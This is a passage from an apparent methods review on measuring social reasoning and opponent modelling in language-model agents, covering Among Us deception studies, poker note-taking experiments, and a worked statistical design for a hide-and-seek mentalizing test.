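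As a first control, Shindo and colleagues removed the impostors, leaving seven crewmates. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the open models tested, completed only about half its tasks. The logs showed models walking back and forth, spinning on the spot or repeatedly opening and closing doors. The researchers then added a route-finder that suggests the next step. With this help, GPT-OSS-120B finished every task, but the other models didn't.

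Shindo and colleagues kept the route-finder switched on for a league of six models, with five crewmates against two impostors. The impostors won about 93% of games. They attribute this mainly to crewmates running out of time, so navigation was still affecting the results. They nevertheless infer from the ratings that social reasoning doesn't improve with model size. The ratings can't support this, because the model with the best crewmate rating was also the best navigator.

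The votes are better evidence. Crewmates who voted chose an impostor 29.9% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from random voting while everyone is alive and two of the six other players are impostors. The chance level changes as players leave the game. After two crewmates have died, a surviving crewmate voting at random picks an impostor half the time, and after one impostor has been expelled the figure falls to 20% or a little more. A tester should therefore calculate the chance level for each vote from the list of survivors. The models were all open ones from 2024 and 2025, so current systems may do better.

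Mirakhor's (2026) master's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, also uses *Among Us*, but lets the players discuss their suspicions before voting. It covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Before and after each discussion, the players estimate how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. Mirakhor can use these estimates to measure detection and deception separately from winning.

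In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly (0.81) with how well it detected impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with its deception score and 0.47 with its ability to survive. An impostor can win by hiding until time runs out or by killing efficiently, without changing anyone's mind. Mirakhor tried Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, and none of them tracked deception better. The problem is in the game results used to calculate the ratings, so a better formula won't fix it. Researchers can detect the problem if the logs record how each game was won and what the players believed beforehand.

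The evidence is too weak to support Mirakhor's conclusion that ratings don't reflect deception at all. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 between ratings and deception is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.6. All 21 models also had negative deception scores when they played against copies of themselves. If no model deceives well, the models differ little in deception, so any relationship with the ratings would be hard to detect.

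The thesis reports that the players' stated suspicions were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the players they rated 70% likely to be impostors were impostors. This makes the answers usable as measurements, but good calibration doesn't show that a player can identify the impostor. In a game with one impostor among five players, a crewmate who gives each of the other four a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing which one is the impostor.

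Mirakhor also had to stop other failures from deciding the games. Models claimed to have been in rooms they had never visited, and impostors confessed to murders. The software therefore records what each player has seen, offers impostors an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie, and rejects statements in which they incriminate themselves. With these checks, the share of impostors' statements containing a false alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. The checks change what the test measures, although Mirakhor describes them as controls. An impostor now only has to choose a lie and defend it, without having to invent one or remember not to confess.

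### Levels of reasoning read from an agent's notes

Some researchers look for social reasoning in what agents write during play. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play poker in sessions of 100 hands. They varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on strategy, and ran each of the four combinations five times. They then graded the notes from level 0 to level 5. Notes at level 0 contain nothing about the opponents. At level 3, the agent predicts what an opponent will do in a given situation, and at level 5 it considers what the opponent thinks of it.

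Agents with notes typically reached level 3 or higher, while those without stayed at level 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling. But the grades were based on the notes, and the software prevented the other agents from writing any, so they would have scored 0 however well they understood their opponents. The same problem affects the finding that only agents with notes bluffed on the basis of an opponent's habits, because Lin and Hou identified such bluffs by the prediction behind them.

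Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that had played, also graded the notes. When GPT-4o regraded 127 samples, the two agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A simple program that looked for key phrases agreed less well, at 0.44. No person graded the notes. Agreement shows only that the graders read the notes in the same way, not that the notes were true. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents against actual play and found that 55% pointed in the right direction, which is no better than guessing. However, stronger descriptions tended to be about players who differed more from the average, so the notes may have contained some real information.

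The agents with notes also followed a standard cautious strategy less often, in 67% of opening decisions compared with 79% for agents that had the same advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret this as the agents exploiting particular opponents. However, the strategy was designed for larger tables and is too cautious for three players, so departing from it could be better play against any opponent. Giving an agent a place to keep notes does not always help. RLGaming's untrained 8-billion-parameter model won 25% of its Secret Mafia test games before the team added a memory for clues about the other players, and 16.7% afterwards. Its win rate rose to 45% only after training on games played by a stronger model.

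A fairer test would question both groups in the same way. The tester could copy each session, ask every agent in the copy what a named opponent will do next, and compare the answer with the actual move. The tester could also check whether the notes affect play by replacing an agent's notes file with one from another session, as Xie and colleagues did with beliefs. If the agent plays just as well with notes about other opponents, it wasn't using its own notes to model the opponents it faced.

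## A complete test worked through with numbers

The following hypothetical test is designed to check whether an agent tracks what its opponent expects it to do. Most of its parts come from the experiments described earlier, and its closest precedent is Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek benchmark.

### The claim and what would refute it

The tester first writes down a claim that a result could contradict. In this test, the claim is that the agent can tell from the record of play alone which move its opponent expects, and uses this to choose its own move.

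*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) shows why expected results should be recorded before any games are played. Lucca wrote a new strategy game and put the questions and expected answers on record before running the test matches. Lucca expected small language models choosing from a menu of legal moves to beat a player that moves at random. An 8-billion-parameter model won 10% of its 50 games against the random player and lost 74%. Because the expectation was on record, Lucca had to report it as refuted.

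In the earlier record, the hider chose left seven times out of ten and the seeker looked left four times out of ten. An order-0 hider tallies the seeker's moves, so it expects the seeker to look right. An order-1 hider assumes that the seeker is tallying the hider's moves, so it expects the seeker to look left. An agent playing seeker has to infer from the hider's behaviour which move the hider expects.

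The main measure could therefore be how often the agent correctly identifies the move its opponent expects next. The tester shows the agent recorded matches and asks this only at points where the two tallies give different answers. With equal numbers of order-0 and order-1 opponents, an agent that relies on either tally alone scores about 50%. The tester might decide that the claim requires more than 60%. The result then refutes the claim if the whole 95% interval for the agent's score lies below 60%, and leaves the question open if the interval includes 60%. The 60% threshold is a judgement, so the tester has to fix it in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with its own bounds.

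### Opponents, rivals and a second game

The live matches are 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with stakes of one point. The agent plays both roles against five opponents:

| Opponent | Setting | What beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | Chooses one option in 70% of rounds | Counting its moves |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | Follows the rule exactly | Alternating |
| k-ToM, order 0 | Volatility −2, temperature −1, both as logarithms | Anticipating a player that tallies the agent's moves |
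| k-ToM, order 1 | The same | Anticipating a player that expects the agent to tally |
| k-ToM, order 2 | The same | Anticipating a player that estimates which of these the agent is doing |

Simple programs, such as a frequency counter and a basic reward learner, should play the same matches as the agent for comparison. A sequence learner should be included too, because k-ToM opponents' moves follow patterns. Devaine and colleagues included such programs among the models they fitted to people's choices. A sequence learner that remembers two moves keeps a separate tally for each of the four possible pairs of recent opponent moves. These programs need very little computing power, so each can play 5,000 matches per opponent, which puts its average within about 0.2 points of the true value.

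The tester also needs to know that the test can detect a mentalizer. An order-2 program should beat the order-1 opponent, and an order-3 program should beat the order-2 opponent. If they don't, a language model's failure to beat those opponents is little evidence that it can't mentalize. A coin-flipper should average zero, and two batches of matches by the same agent should differ only by chance.

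The names and order of the options also affect an agent's choices. Sohail and colleagues replaced Rock, Paper and Scissors with the letters J, Q and Z because language models are biased towards some words. In one of Lucca's experiments, a small Llama model picked the first listed option in 66% of decisions, compared with 27% expected from uniform choice. In hide-and-seek, an agent that chose the first option 60% of the time would lose about 5 points per match to an order-0 opponent that had learned the habit. The tester should therefore use neutral letters and shuffle their order in every round.

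Chicken is the transfer game. The agent's best move in hide-and-seek is the one its opponent expects less, but in Chicken it is the one the opponent expects more, because an opponent that expects a hawk will probably give way and one that expects a dove probably won't. An agent that has only learned to do the unexpected will therefore score below 50%. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 5 and 0), the difference in value between the opponent's two options depends on its belief in the same way in both games, so its choices are equally noisy.

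The agent sees 200 short records of Chicken and makes one choice for each, which the prompt describes as the final round. The records should be balanced so that always playing hawk, always playing dove and following either player's tally each score about half. Each record needs a fresh session, because an earlier game in a language model's prompt might affect its choice. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* describes a similar effect in people, whose experience of the Prisoner's Dilemma changes how they then play Chicken.

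### Forecasts and supplied beliefs

For the main measure, the tester prepares 60 recorded matches of 30 rounds, 15 for each combination of role and opponent order (0 or 1). A program that ignores the opponent should play the agent's side in these recordings. Xie and colleagues used one whose preference drifted back and forth about every seven rounds, which gave the opponents something to learn. The tester picks ten points after round 10 in each match, for a total of 600 questions. At each point, the agent says which move the opponent expects and gives probabilities for that expectation and for the opponent's next move.

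At the same 600 points, the agent also chooses a move under three conditions: with no belief supplied, with the program's true belief, and with a shuffled belief taken from another match. The shuffled belief will favour the same move as the true one about half the time, so the tester should also report results for the points where the two favour different moves and a wrong belief can do harm.

Together with Chicken, these parts take about 2,600 answers. The live matches need many more.

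### How many matches

A 50-round match between even players has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so the average of 20 matches has a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points.

Suppose the tester wants to detect an edge of δ = 2 points per match, which means winning 52% of rounds. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of matches is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.07 / δ]² ≈ 98

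With two roles and five opponents, the test requires 98 × 50 × 10 = 49,000 decisions. Fewer matches are enough against the scripts, because good play against the coin earns about 20 points. Playing 20 matches per role against each script reduces the total to 33,400 decisions.

An edge of two points is small but realistic. The people in Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment earned the equivalent of about 1.5 points per 50 rounds, an edge that would take about 174 matches to detect. Sohail and colleagues planned their inspection-game comparisons to detect differences of 0.8 standard deviations. In hide-and-seek that would be 5.7 points per match, so a test planned that way would usually miss a 1.5-point edge.

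The formula assumes that rounds are independent, but a real agent can have good and bad matches. For 20 matches, Xie and colleagues report some intervals that extend about 2.2 points either side of the average and others that extend 3.9. A pilot can show which figure applies. At 3.9, detecting a 2-point edge would take about 150 matches. Matches can also be too alike. Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches against win-stay/lose-shift, so the calculated interval ran from 48 to 48, but 20 nearly identical matches can't remove all uncertainty.

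If ten combinations are tested separately, a coin-flipper has a 40% chance of a "significant" result in at least one of them. The tester can name two main comparisons in advance, one against order 1 and one against order 2, with both roles combined. Each then has 196 matches and a margin of about ±1 point. For the rest, a package such as *evalci* (2026) adjusts the significance levels across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

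The answers to the 600 questions about recorded matches aren't independent either, because an agent that misreads an opponent in round 12 may still misread it in round 15. If answers from the same match have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent answers. The 600 answers are then equivalent to about 162 independent ones, and the margin for a score near 60% is ±7.5 percentage points instead of ±3.9. Ignoring the correlation would make the standard error 48% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

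Recorded matches have one statistical advantage because every agent answers the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question to remove the variation in difficulty. Live matches don't allow this because their histories diverge. Comparing two language models in live play with the same statistical power therefore takes 196 matches for each model in every combination of role and opponent.

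### Invalid answers

When Lucca's two small models wrote their moves as free text, 98% of the moves were malformed or illegal, so the models' losses showed almost nothing about their strategy. Having models choose from a menu removes this problem, and Sohail and colleagues' software also accepted only the listed options. But the random player still beat both of Lucca's models when they chose from a menu, so a model can make valid moves and still play badly.

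Some answers may still be missing or cut short. The tester could replace each with a random move, as Xie and colleagues did, or give the point to the opponent, as Devaine and colleagues did when people answered late. Late answers occurred in only about 0.5% of their rounds. If 5% of answers were missing, the choice would decide the result, because random moves would reduce an edge of 2 points to 1.9, while giving the point away would turn it into a loss of 0.6. Random replacement is the better rule for this test, as long as the tester reports how often it happened. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) counts illegal moves separately from the games lost because of them. Its models made illegal moves, but almost none lost a game because of them.

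A missing answer to the main question counts as wrong, and a missing probability gets a squared error of 1. This penalty is severe enough that the tester should report the error both with and without it. One of Xie and colleagues' models gave valid forecasts 97% of the time, and the penalty for the other 3% raised its error from 0.070 to 0.098. Server failures aren't the agent's mistakes, so they should be treated differently. Xie and colleagues repeated 13 failed requests out of 804 without changing anything, and kept the original failures on record.

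The tester shouldn't correct an answer after the match has been played. If better software later reads a previously unreadable reply as "J", the opponent has still responded to the random move that replaced it, and the rest of the match followed from that move. The tester should instead run the match again and report both versions. To avoid reruns, the tester can get the prompts and software working beforehand on practice matches whose random seeds never appear in the real test.

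### Information the agent should not have

The prompt for the main test should describe the rules and payoffs and call the opponent only "the other player", without naming its type or listing possible strategies. Xie and colleagues' live prompts for GPT-5.4 included a glossary of candidate strategies, which may have made identifying the opponent more like a multiple-choice question. A separate condition can name the opponent's type, and any improvement over the main test then shows how much of the difficulty lay in identifying the opponent.

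Training data are harder to control. The code and tutorials for tomsup are public, so a language model may have seen them. If it recognises the program and carries out the calculation, it is still tracking what the opponent expects, so the claim still holds. A memorised recipe, such as alternating against a certain kind of opponent, would be more misleading, because the model could score well without tracking what the opponent expects.

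Rounds in which the opponent can't see the agent's move help separate the two. Suppose an order-0 opponent sees the agent choose J three times, and then the agent chooses Q in five rounds that both players know are hidden from the opponent. If the tally starts with one imaginary round of J and one of Q, the opponent's tally still puts J at 4/5, while a tally of all eight moves puts it at 4/10. The published program has no hidden rounds, so the tester has to add a rule that skips the update after them. A recipe learned from the tutorials is unlikely to cover that rule.

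### Reading the results

| Result | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to beat the biased coin | Nothing about mentalizing, because the agent may have misread its role | Correct the prompt on practice matches |
| Beats only the scripts | The agent learns habits | Replay the order-1 opponent's moves as a fixed recording |
| Beats order 1 but forecasts poorly | It has found a rule that works against this program | Compare it with the sequence learner, then try order 3 |
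| Forecasts well but acts badly | It tracks expectations without using them | Supply the true belief and check that it understands its role |
| Acts well only with the true belief supplied | It can use a belief but not infer one | Give it longer records, then name the opponent's type |
| Succeeds at everything and transfers to Chicken | The claim, for opponents of this kind | Try hidden rounds, new wording and opponents other than k-ToM |

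Real results may fall between these rows. For example, an agent might average +17 against the coin, +2.6 against order 1 and +0.4 against order 2, and name the expected move in 54% of the 600 questions. With a margin of ±1 point, it clearly beats order 1 but not order 2. The interval around 54% is about 46% to 62%, which includes both 50% and 60%, so the main question is still open.

Running more recorded matches could settle the question, though running more live ones wouldn't. With 240 recorded matches instead of 60, the interval would be half as wide. If the agent still scored 54%, the interval would run from about 50% to 58%, and the result would refute the claim. The agent's success against order 1 would then need another explanation, and the tester could look first at the sequence learner's score. If the sequence learner also earned about 2.6 points per match, the agent might have learned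 the same patterns.
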